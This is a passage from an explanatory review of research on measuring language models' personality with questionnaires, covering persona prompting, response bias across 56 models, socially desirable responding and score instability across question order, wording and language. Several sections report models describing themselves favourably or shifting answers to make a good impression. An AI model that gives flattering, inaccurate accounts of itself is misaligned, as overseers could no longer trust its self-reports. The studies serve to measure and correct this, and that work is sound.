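In the shaping experiment, the researchers added a trait level to each biography. They created nine levels by combining 104 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely". At level 4 for extraversion, the character is "a bit introverted", "a bit silent" and "a bit timid", and at level 9 "extremely extraverted", "extremely talkative" and "extremely bold". Five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies make 2,250 prompts.

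The models then answered the IPIP-NEO. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the level in the prompt had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the score for that trait. A rank correlation shows whether scores rise in the right order, but not by how much. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.98 in GPT-4o and 0.80 in Mistral 7B Instruct. But GPT-4o's median extraversion score rose from 1.02 at the lowest level to 4.90 at the highest, almost the full scale, while Mistral's rose only from 2.32 to 3.10.

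Setting all five traits in one prompt was harder than setting a single trait. The average difference between scores at the lowest and highest levels fell from 3.54 points to 2.52 for GPT-4o, and from 2.01 to 0.62 for Flan-PaLM 8B.

So far this only shows that a model told it is talkative will agree that it is. In a harder test, the researchers gave Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o the same 2,250 descriptions and asked them to write Facebook status updates as the person described. The target was 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the others.

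The researchers scored these updates with Apply Magic Sauce rather than a language model. This tool predicts personality from text and was trained on people's social media posts. Its training data had never been public, so the tested models are unlikely to have been trained on it. Earlier research found that the tool's predictions for human text correlate moderately with the writers' own questionnaire scores.

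Questionnaire scores and text scores for the same trait correlated at 0.67 on average across the four models. Serapio-García and colleagues note that this is higher than the 0.38 an earlier study found for people, and conclude that the questionnaire predicts personality in the models' writing.

The comparison favors the models, because nobody had told the people in the earlier study to be "extremely bold" in both the questionnaire and their posts. The prompt by itself can produce a high correlation. In GPT-4o, the prompted level of extraversion correlated at 0.98 with the questionnaire and at 0.83 with the text. Even if the two measures shared only the prompt, we would still expect them to correlate at about 0.98 × 0.83 = 0.81 among the prompts that set extraversion. A better test, which the study doesn't report, would be whether, among prompts with the same trait level, those with higher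 questionnaire scores also produce more extraverted text.

The experiment still shows that a persona set by prompt carries over from multiple-choice answers to free writing, and that a scoring method that is neither a questionnaire nor a language model can detect it. The text reflects the intended trait but can exaggerate it to the point of caricature. For example, one update written at extremely high neuroticism describes a worry about drowning in the bath.

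### What the study claims

Serapio-García and colleagues conclude that the personality some models simulate under specific prompting configurations is reliable and valid, and that the evidence is stronger for larger and instruction-tuned models. This does not make the BFI valid for language models in general, so scores from a new model or a new prompt need their own check.

The researchers make stronger claims elsewhere. In discussing the social media experiment, for example, they write that questionnaire answers accurately capture "latent" levels of personality in the models. The evidence for that is much weaker, because the prompts specified those levels in advance. Serapio-García was more cautious when the study came out, telling Gates Cambridge that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

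### One actor or many respondents?

The main objection concerns the simulated respondents. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, compare the method to having one person take the test as many different characters, then declaring the test valid based on the results. Good coefficients would show that the person plays the characters consistently, but would provide little evidence about the person's own personality.

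The biographies make this a serious worry. Most list hobbies, jobs and favourite foods, but some come close to answering the items. One character has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out, another is "usually very shy", and a third says people notice how organized they are. A model that gives the first character a high neuroticism score on both questionnaires is following the description, and this kind of agreement raises the convergent correlation.

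The 1,250 combinations also repeat 50 biographies with small changes of wording, and two of the 50 are nearly identical to two others. The high statistical significance of the correlations therefore means less than it would with 1,250 independent respondents.

Serapio-García and colleagues answer that controlled variation is necessary because identical runs have no differences in scores to correlate. Random sampling creates differences, but they can't be linked across tests, because the third random run of one questionnaire has no connection with the third run of another. A fixed biography provides that link, and anyone can reproduce it. Varying the wording also checks whether the results depend on one phrasing.

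Critics have run into the same difficulty. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) also gave questionnaires to models without personas, but the answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures.

This answer explains why the researchers needed personas, but the study still tested role-play rather than default character. The distinction matters because correlations between the questionnaires, like those between judged answers and self-reports, don't depend on the overall level of the scores. One questionnaire may well have produced higher scores than the other without weakening the correlation. From the smallest Flan-PaLM to the largest, median BFI agreeableness rose from 3.33 to 3.89, while scores on the IPIP-NEO were more stable. Whether a chatbot is agreeable by default depends on the level,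 which the validation largely did not test.

Sühr and colleagues also question whether the five traits are the right ones for describing the simulated population. They gave the BFI-2 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using personas from the validation study. When people take the test, its items fall into five clear groups, one per trait. None of the models' answers produced these groups, although GPT-4's partly separated ordinary items from reverse-keyed ones. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the test is not measurement invariant between people and models.

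Their samples were small, with 100 completed questionnaires per setting for a 60-item test. Serapio-García and colleagues ran a similar analysis on larger samples but treated it as exploratory, because they considered their repeated personas unsuitable for it. More than 72% of the IPIP-NEO items fell into the expected groups for GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Even the best models therefore reproduce the human structure imperfectly, and some models with high alphas reproduce less than half of it.

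### An early test with equivalent prompts

In 2023, Gupta and colleagues also tested models without personas. They gave the 300 items to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models, using prompts from three earlier studies. One prompt offered lettered options, another offered numbered options, and the third asked for a number from 1 to 5. They then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. They set the temperature to 0.01, so chance had almost no effect on the answers.

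ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with the lettered options, 3.22 with the numbered ones and 2.47 with the plain scale. Gupta and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each model, covering changes to the prompt and to the order of the options for each trait. ChatGPT's scores differed by a statistically significant amount in 29 of the 30 comparisons. For Llama 2, the count was 24 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 26 for the one with 13 billion and 19 for the one with 70 billion.

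The published scores need caution because they may be average levels of agreement rather than trait scores. When the lettered options were reversed, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items and almost as uniformly on openness, which includes reverse-keyed items such as "Dislike changes". Most likely, the model chose "moderately accurate" nearly every time and nobody flipped the scores for the reverse-keyed items. Correcting the scoring would do little to make the questionnaire valid, since a model that agrees with opposite statements isn't giving a consistent description of itself.

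The same model, Llama 2-Chat 13B, had alphas of 0.87 to 0.93 in the validation study. The two findings are compatible because Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompt much less. Their five rating instructions for the BFI differ in phrases such as "rate how much you agree" and "rate your level of agreement", and all five list the same options from 1 to 5 in the same order. Their results show that scores remain stable under small rewordings when a persona is present. They did not test reversing the scale, which later studies have done with more and newer models.

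## Answers that ignore the question: response bias in 56 models

A model still gets a trait score if it picks "moderately accurate" for nearly every item, as Llama 2-Chat 13B apparently did for neuroticism in Gupta and colleagues' test. Sühr and colleagues measured this response bias in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-item Big Five questionnaire without personas and calculated an "agree bias" for each model. This is the average score on ordinary items minus the average on reverse-keyed items after their scores are flipped. The two averages should be about equal, since both kinds of item measure the same traits. A respondent who fully agrees with everything averages 5 on the ordinary items and 1 on the reverse-keyed ones, for a bias of 4.

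The average bias was close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online, compared with 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's bias was higher than that of 89% of people but still within the normal human range, while the other two models were far outside it.

Three models are too few to show whether this is a general problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, and the other 46 were open-weight, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered the IPIP-NEO and a set of questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking, with no persona, at temperature 0 and with every item in a fresh chat. Each model counted as one respondent.

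### Splitting an answer into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues start from a simple model of a single answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

- x is the answer the respondent gives, before any flipping.
- m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.
- θ (theta) is the respondent's level of the trait, on the same scale.
- k is the keying of the item. It is +1 for a forward item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item.
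- b is the response bias, a constant push towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks.

The error term covers everything else that affects a particular answer, and it largely averages out over many items. The mean raw answers to the two kinds of item are then:

forward mean = θ + b

reverse mean = 2m − θ + b

The trait moves the two means in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. The trait is therefore the midpoint plus half the difference between the means, and the bias is half their sum minus the midpoint.

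Suppose a model's mean answer is 4.2 on forward extraversion items and 3.4 on reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.4, so the trait is 3.4. Half the sum is 3.8, so the bias is 0.8. The model is only slightly extraverted and leans strongly towards agreement. A questionnaire with forward items only would report 4.2, and nothing in its answers would reveal the mistake. (The agree bias of Sühr and colleagues is twice b, so their 1.5 corresponds to a b of 0.75.)

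The same reasoning shows what distinguishes a group of respondents from one another. If they differ only in the trait, those with a higher θ have a higher forward mean and a lower reverse mean, and the two means correlate negatively across the group. If they differ only in bias, a higher b raises both means and the correlation is positive. When both vary, independently of each other, the covariance of the two means is the variance of b minus the variance of θ. Dividing by the sum of the two variances gives the correlation, ρ, and a little rearranging gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

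bias share = Var(b) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

A correlation of −1 therefore means that respondents differ only in the trait, 0 means that trait and bias contribute equally, and +1 means that respondents differ only in bias.

### Models against people

In 20,993 people who took the IPIP-NEO, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. In the 56 models, it was between +0.61 and +0.81. So bias accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation between people and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. Random error pulls both correlations towards zero, so the true gap is, if anything, wider.

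These percentages describe differences between models and don't mean that 81 to 90% of any one score is bias. If every developer trained its chatbot to be equally agreeable, θ would hardly vary, and even a modest bias would account for most of the remaining differences. The percentages therefore cast doubt on rankings of models by score, but they are less informative about whether chatbots in general are agreeable.

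The size of the bias is therefore worth reporting separately. On the scale the paper uses for all its instruments, the mean absolute bias ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 across models, compared with 0.09 for people. The human figure understates the bias of individual people because it describes an average respondent, in whom leanings towards agreement and disagreement cancel out, whereas each model is measured individually. The comparison of correlations doesn't have this problem.

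The bias declines with capability but does not disappear. It averaged 0.48 in the open-weight models and 0.23 in the proprietary ones, and Meyer and colleagues still found substantial bias in Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. It was also larger for the risk instruments (0.51) than for the personality instruments (0.30), possibly because models have seen more personality questionnaires in training. Since 46 of the 56 models are open-weight, and many of those are small, the 81 to 90% range probably describes that group better than the leading commercial models. Ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate. Several models come from the same families, so the sample contains fewer than 56 independent respondents.

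### How one-sided questionnaires look reliable

The bias also affects reliability, because differences in how much respondents tend to agree make their answers to forward items correlate. Suppose bias is the only difference between models, and the raw answers to any two of ten items correlate at 0.6. If all ten items are forward, the average correlation is 0.6 and alpha is 0.94. If five are reverse-keyed, reverse-scoring them makes the correlation negative for the 25 pairs that combine a forward and a reversed item. The other 20 pairs still correlate at 0.6, so the average falls to about −0.07 and alpha becomes negative.

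Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. They define "response orthogonality" as the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. In a questionnaire, these are the reverse-keyed items. Across 29 instruments, response orthogonality correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items in models, but only at −0.41 in people. Instruments with few or no reversed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 in models. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items dropped to about zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52. Human answers were less consistent than the models' on one-sided instruments and more consistent on balanced ones, as we would expect if people were responding to the content.

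The pattern held when the researchers showed the models their earlier answers, read their token probabilities directly or reversed the answer scale. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten combinations they tried. The pattern was also similar in models above and below 7.5 billion parameters.

Reliability coefficients can also mislead because alpha is only meaningful as reliability if the items of a trait share one main influence. Sühr and colleagues obtained an average alpha of 0.94 for Llama 2 with personas on the BFI-2, higher than the human 0.87, but Llama 2's answers fitted that assumption very poorly. People's answers didn't fit it well either, though their fit improved to near-acceptable levels once the statistical model allowed for subscales and a general tendency to agree. Sühr and colleagues could not estimate this fuller version for the language models.

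These findings are compatible with the alphas above 0.95 that the 18-model validation study found on the same IPIP-NEO. That study compared each model with itself under many personas. If a model's bias is the same under every persona, it adds a constant to each item's score, which distorts only the level of the scores and not the correlations between items.

### Making a profile by choosing items

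A respondent's score depends on the proportion of reverse-keyed items, p. After the answers to those items are flipped, the expected score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the trait and b is the bias. The table applies this formula to the model from the worked example, which has a trait of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8.

| Items used | Proportion reversed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward items only | 0 | 4.20 |
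| Same mix as BFI-44 openness | 2 of 10 | 3.88 |
| Same mix as BFI-44 extraversion | 3 of 8 | 3.60 |
| Balanced | 1 of 2 | 3.40 |
| Reverse-keyed items only | All | 2.60 |

The same model can score as strongly extraverted or mildly introverted without changing any of its answers. Even an honest researcher who uses the BFI-44 gets a distorted profile, because the same bias adds 0.48 to openness and only 0.20 to extraversion. A model with equal levels of both traits would therefore look more open than extraverted.

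Meyer and colleagues computed profiles from forward items only and from reversed items only. The average human profile barely changed, but the models' profiles shifted by amounts that depended on each model's response bias. Someone could therefore make a model look cautious or outgoing by choosing which items to include.

The obvious remedy is a questionnaire with equal numbers of both kinds of item. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale for half the items. This would take less work than writing new items, but nobody has tested it yet. Reversing the scale for all items does not help.

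### Is it a tendency to agree?

Sühr and colleagues suspected that chatbots agree too readily because developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who may like being agreed with. Psychologists call the tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that its effect in human surveys is about 10%.

Later evidence doesn't support a general tendency to agree. In Meyer and colleagues' sample, some models leaned towards the upper end of the scale and others towards the lower end. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also reports that, on yes-or-no questions, some models are strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". In Braun's own experiment, with almost 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, models leaned towards "no" in English.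 Training for agreeable conversation is unlikely to produce a lean towards "no", although Meyer and colleagues did not test any models that hadn't yet had such training.

Models may instead misunderstand reversed items, which would violate the decomposition's assumption that b is the same for both kinds of item. If a model answered "tends to be quiet" as if it said "tends to be talkative", its forward and reverse means would both equal θ. The formulas would then put its trait at exactly 3 and count the difference between θ and 3 as bias, even though its forward answers reflected the trait perfectly.

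*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) offers some evidence for this explanation. It compares language models' survey answers with people's, and treats "decision models" separately from generative models. The typical generative model leaned towards agreement by only 0.21 human standard deviations, while the decision models' lean ranged from −0.27 to +3.54. In several decision models, nearly all of the shift came from reverse-keyed items, and their answers to forward items were closer to people's. Every model in the study also distinguished between forward and reversed wording less sharply than people did.

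Misreading is probably not the main explanation for the bias in personality questionnaires. Negation is the most likely source of confusion, but when Meyer and colleagues removed the reversed items that contain a negation, the correlations for the Big Five changed by no more than 0.08. They also found that a model's bias is fairly stable in direction and size within a questionnaire. If misreading were the cause, a model that describes itself as agreeable and calm would seem biased upwards on agreeableness and downwards on neuroticism. The cause of the bias is still unknown, and the two studies differ enough in models and questions that both could be right about their own material.

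### Differences that are not bias

Models could still have individual tendencies that these questionnaires fail to measure. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for them with a much larger set of questions. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words, five times per word, on scales such as how positive, concrete or morally good each word is. This produced 74.9 million ratings. With so many words, they could separate a model's general lean towards high or low ratings from how it rates particular words.

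These particular views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models, so models differ in stable ways that response bias cannot explain. Whether this affects how they behave towards users is an open question, and an unusual rating of a word is very different from a trait like conscientiousness.

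### Why balanced keying leaves social desirability in place

Social desirability depends on an item's content, so the formulas include it in the trait estimate even when the questionnaire is perfectly balanced. Suppose a model's training favours flattering answers, which raises its forward mean for extraversion by 0.5 and lowers its reverse mean by 0.5. The bias estimate stays the same, and the trait estimate rises by 0.5.

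Meyer and colleagues accept this. It limits what their remedy can achieve, and it means that some of the 10 to 19% of variation they attribute to traits may reflect differences in how favourably models describe themselves.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs of such differences. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and looked for patterns shared across all of them. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, although the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, values and well-being. To interpret it, they had three psychology interns rate 300 of the items, 289 of which had enough answers from the models to analyze. Models at one end of the component, such as GPT-5.4-Pro, tended to endorse socially desirable statements and to reject statements that claim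 an inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations. Models at the other end, such as Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, did the reverse.

The interpretation is only partial, because desirability, inner life and four other rated properties together explained 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the component. Response bias, which the analysis did not separate out, could explain much of the rest. The 47.1% can't be compared with Meyer and colleagues' 81 to 90%, because the first figure describes variation across many questionnaires and the second describes two sources of variation within a single trait.

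### Forced choice between equally flattering statements

An established way for psychologists to limit self-flattering answers is to ask respondents to choose between two equally desirable statements. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this on nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families.

They began with 98 Big Five statements and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate from 1 to 9 how desirable each one is in an adult. They checked these ratings against human norms. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs in which the two statements belonged to different traits but had nearly the same rating. The ratings within a pair differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most. The models answered the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, they rated each statement from 1 to 7. In the other, they indicated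 on a seven-point scale which statement in a pair was more accurate.

Each model played 50 invented personas with known trait levels. It answered every questionnaire twice as each persona, once when told to be as honest as possible and once when told to make a really good impression. The measure of distortion is the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across personas. Following common conventions, Okada and colleagues treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a questionnaire with values above 0.5.

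The researchers scored the pairs with a statistical model in which each statement's appeal depends on the respondent's trait level, and the answer depends on the difference in appeal between the two statements. The resulting scores can be compared across personas. If a program instead counted how often a persona chose each trait, the counts would always add up to 30, and no persona could score high on every trait.

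With ordinary ratings, telling the models to impress moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and most models' overall distortion was above 0.5. The shifts were about as large as those of people told to fake. With matched pairs, every model's distortion fell sharply, typically to below 0.5 and often close to zero, although some models still shifted noticeably.

The improvement came with some loss of accuracy. Scores from the pairs correlated less well with the personas' intended traits, though most correlations stayed at 0.50 or higher. Part of the loss may have occurred because 60 ratings contain more information than 30 comparisons.

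The measure of distortion can be large even when the shift is small, because it divides the average shift by the variation between personas. If the shift is similar across personas, with an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the distortion is 3. The experiment also measures how much a model can flatter on request. If the model's "honest" answers are already too favourable, the comparison doesn't detect that error because both conditions share it. Matched pairs don't remove every response bias either, because a model can still prefer the left or right side of the scale.

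### Five traits in 244 models

If models mostly differ in bias and favourable self-description, the five traits should be hard to tell apart in a large sample. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, who also wrote the position paper on whether models have traits, tested 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026). They first assessed five Big Five questionnaires for content validity. None of the original human items described language models well enough, but items adapted for models could, so they used the best of the five questionnaires for the main test. This answers the common objection that models fail these tests only because the items mention parties and belongings.

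The results were still poor. Differences between models accounted for 3% of the total variation in scores. Four of the five traits were practically indistinguishable, correlating with each other at 0.92 or higher, whereas different traits were almost unrelated in John and colleagues' data on people. A general tendency to describe oneself favourably would produce such high correlations, and so could response bias if the items were not balanced.

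Zierahn and colleagues found that models hardly differ in their scores (the 3%), and Meyer and colleagues found that where models do differ, the cause is mostly bias (the 81 to 90%). Both findings make it doubtful that a Big Five profile can distinguish one chatbot from another.

Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions had more socially desirable scores. This suggests that training is one source of the flattering profile that many studies report. The profile may still be accurate. Developers train chatbots to be considerate and careful, so a tuned model may describe itself as more agreeable because it has become more agreeable. Only comparing its answers with its behaviour can show whether it has.

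### Do the biases survive when a judge scores free text?

No published study appears to have applied the split between trait and bias to written answers scored by a judge. Hoppe and colleagues' procedure would allow it, because their judge rates agreement with both forward and reversed BFI items. Researchers would only need to run it on many models and correlate the forward-item and reversed-item means across models before reverse-scoring. Some problem with item direction may remain in written answers, since five reverse-keyed items lowered alpha in Zheng and colleagues' text-based test, although the rater may have caused this.

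In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, human and AI raters judged samples of free text against statements randomly worded forward or reversed, so a rater's tendency to agree should roughly cancel out. Measuring that tendency would require comparing the ratings for the two wordings.

There is one fairly close test of social desirability. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models with personas describe ambiguous pictures and inkblots and complete unfinished sentences. A second model scored these texts and derived trait levels from them. The researchers repeated the test with the persona in a job interview, where it was meant to "show your best self", and in a confidential counselling session. They then calculated what proportion of the changed answers had moved in the more common direction. A value of 0.5 means no preferred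 direction, and 1 means that all moved the same way.

On the Big Five, the value was slightly higher for an ordinary questionnaire (0.60 to 0.61) than for the judged texts (0.50 to 0.56). The difference was larger for suicidal thoughts. Of the questionnaire answers that changed, 71% moved in the healthier direction in the job interview and 88% in the counselling session, while the judged texts showed no consistent shift of this kind.

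The judged scores were also much less stable. Agreement with the neutral condition, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.84 to 0.85 for the Big Five questionnaire and 0.23 to 0.63 for the texts. Agreement on suicidal thoughts was close to zero or negative, and there were only 15 personas, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. The judged scores also matched the personas' Big Five levels exactly in 24 to 33% of cases, slightly below the questionnaire's 37%.

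Wang and colleagues changed both the questions and the scoring, so we can't tell from their results which change reduced the drift. An inkblot gives a model little indication of what a flattering answer would be, whereas a BFI item makes it obvious, even when the model answers in a sentence and a judge assigns the number.

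## Changing the order, wording and language of the questions

A score can also move when a researcher changes a detail that has nothing to do with the trait. Gupta and colleagues found this in ChatGPT and Llama 2 in 2023, when they changed the answer format. The largest follow-up is PERSIST, a set of tests by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million answers, mostly from open-weight models with between 1 billion and several hundred billion parameters. (The abstract counts 25 models, while the methods section lists 29, two of them Claude models.)

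### 250 orders of the same questions

The models answered the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Both questionnaires use the same 1 to 5 scale. In the main test, the researchers asked the questions one by one in a single conversation at temperature 0, and repeated this in 250 random orders.

They measured instability as the standard deviation of the 250 answers to each question, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. If a model answers "is talkative" with a 4 in 225 of the orders and a 3 in the other 25, the standard deviation is 0.3. An average of 0.3 across all questions could mean that the answers to every question occasionally change by a point, or that the answers to a few questions vary widely while the rest never change.

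Larger models were more consistent, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations over 0.3. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may be an artefact, because larger models also gave more extreme answers. For example, answers that average 4.9 and never fall below 4 can't have a standard deviation above 0.3.

Question order matters only because the model's earlier answers stay in its context. At temperature 0, a model that gets each item in a fresh chat should give the same answer wherever the item appears in the list. Researchers can therefore avoid order effects by asking each item separately, as Serapio-García and colleagues did.

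Changing the wording also affects answers in separate chats. The researchers had a large Qwen model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked and improved. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added to the variation that reordering produced. In the 19 smaller models it made no significant difference, perhaps because reordering had already made their answers unstable.

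With paraphrased questions, keeping the earlier answers in the conversation made the small models much less consistent and the large ones more consistent. The large models may only be matching what they have already written, which would be weak evidence of a stable disposition. The p-value reported for the large models is below 0.001, but a signed-rank test on four models can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, so the test must have counted smaller units, such as individual questions. The p-value therefore gives little evidence about whether a fifth large model would behave the same way.

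Tosato and colleagues also adapted both questionnaires for language models, as Zheng and colleagues had done with the BFI. The adapted items were about as unstable as the originals, so a poor fit between human questionnaires and chatbots can't be the only cause of the instability.

### Reasoning and personas

Reasoning before answering made the answers more variable in most of the models tested. Yet the models were generally more certain of the number they finally chose, at least in the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families. This is probably because a model writes a different justification each time and then picks the number that fits it. The researchers ran this comparison at temperature 0.6 because reasoning models perform poorly at 0, so chance could change any word of the justification as well as the final number.

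Persona instructions changed the trait scores greatly but had mixed effects on stability. A Buddhist monk persona made the answers more consistent, while a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia made them less consistent. Tosato and colleagues suggest that inconsistency might be a sign of misalignment, meaning that a model's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. The evidence for this is thin. Disorganised thinking is one of the criteria for schizophrenia, so a model given that persona may have answered inconsistently because it was following its instructions.

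They also conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. This conclusion goes well beyond the data, which are questionnaire answers, with no test of behaviour in other tasks.

### Comparing two models that differ by 0.2

Suppose one model averages 4.0 for extraversion and another 4.2, and each model's answers to a question vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. How much this variation affects the trait score depends on whether the answers to the eight extraversion items rise and fall together. If they vary independently, much of the variation cancels out in the mean, and the trait score has a standard deviation of 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. If they all move together, the standard deviation stays at 0.3.

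The difference between two scores varies √2 times as much as either score alone. If the variation is roughly normal, a researcher who tests each model once will rank the two in the wrong order about 9% of the time when the items are independent, and about 32% of the time when they vary together.

Trait scores can vary between runs because of random sampling, even when the order of the questions doesn't change. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives BFI results for three OpenAI models over 20 runs each. GPT-4o's trait scores had standard deviations between 0.25 and 0.39.

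Averaging over 250 question orders reduces the standard error of the difference in the example to about 0.03, even if scores on the items rise and fall together, so a gap of 0.2 is clear. With 20 runs, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o in conscientiousness (4.69 against 4.12) is about seven times its standard error. The gap in neuroticism (2.11 against 1.98) is only 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

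0.3 is not especially large by human standards. The same table gives a standard deviation of 0.90 for extraversion among people. Combined with the retest correlation of 0.85 that John and colleagues report, this implies that one person's score typically varies by about 0.90 × √(1 − 0.85), or 0.35, between sittings. The questionnaire is still useful for people because they differ enough from one another. The three OpenAI models, however, span only 0.11 points on openness and 0.15 on neuroticism, so an error of this size can determine how they rank.

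### Profiles that survive translation

The evidence for stability is better when the conditions stay fixed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models answered 157 items from seven questionnaires five times in English and five times in Chinese, with each item in its own chat and the same instructions every time. The subjects included the Big Five, moral values and attitudes to social hierarchy.

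The researchers then trained classifiers on four of the five runs and used them to identify which model had produced the fifth. The classifiers were right 81 to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Classifiers trained only on English answers identified the model behind Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% in the opposite direction. Each model's answers therefore have distinctive features that recur across runs and partly carry over between the two languages.

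A consistent response pattern is not necessarily a personality trait. A stable response bias or a habit of declining certain questions would also help a classifier identify the model. The prompt allowed "N/A" for items with no stable equivalent in an AI, and the pattern of missing answers was enough to identify the model 67 to 78% of the time.

The high retest correlations in this study also measure something different from the human ones, because John and colleagues correlated scores across people, whereas Shao and colleagues correlated answers across items within one model. A model that always rejects cruelty and endorses fairness will get a high correlation even if its extraversion score changes between tests. Several of the extraversion-related measures were among the less repeatable.

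Switching the language changed the models' profiles but left them recognizable. Across the nine models, scores in Chinese tended to be higher for extraversion and for the moral weight of authority, loyalty and purity, and lower for agreeableness, emotional stability, openness and fairness. GPT-5.4's scores changed the least.

Missing answers may explain some of this. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese, 17.2% against 9.5% on average, even after up to five attempts per item. For Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figures were 34.1% and 6.5%. Shao and colleagues average the remaining valid answers, so Kimi-K2's English and Chinese profiles are based partly on different items. Missing answers can also upset the balance between forward- and reverse-keyed items, which increases response bias in the score.

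*Cultural bias or universal traits?*, a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, used more repetitions. Chinese researchers gave the 60-item BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat, according to the Hungarian news report *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (PCWPlus). Each chatbot took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also took it in French. The language affected the answers of several models. However, the resulting profiles did not match the outlook of the countries where the chatbots were developed, according to RedUSERS's *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026).

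Thirty repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation for large differences, but the translation could still cause them. If the Chinese version of an item is a slightly stronger statement than the English one, a respondent who hasn't changed will agree with it less.

Translation seems less likely to fully explain a difference in scores between two languages when the subject is more common in one language's texts than in the other's. *AIPsychoBench* compares models' scores in several languages with their scores on the same scales in English. One of the largest gaps was on a set of items about basing one's self-worth on God's love, where the models scored higher in Arabic than in English by an average of 20.2% of the maximum score. Devotional writing may well make up a larger share of the models' Arabic training data than of their English training data, though the comparison doesn't test this.

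### Why more repeats do not settle the matter

These results fit together if a score contains two separate kinds of error. One is chance variation between runs, with a standard deviation σ_r. The other, σ_c, is the variation between conditions, such as wordings or languages. If a researcher runs the test n times under each of c conditions, the typical error in the model's average is

error = √(σ_c²/c + σ_r²/(c·n))

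Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings (σ_c) and 0.1 between runs of the same wording (σ_r). A hundred runs with a single wording would show excellent repeatability but still have an error of 0.30, because repetition reduces only the error from variation between runs. Ten runs with each of ten wordings would reduce the error to 0.10.

In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), DeepSeek answered a BFI questionnaire and three altered versions of it, scored as totals. Its extraversion averaged 46.4 on the original and 52.1 on the third variant, with a standard deviation of only about 2.5 on each. Openness rose by 5.5 points, with a standard deviation below 2. The study describes DeepSeek as generally consistent and the deviations as slight. That description fits agreeableness and neuroticism, where no variant differed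 from the original by more than 1.4 points, but not extraversion or openness.

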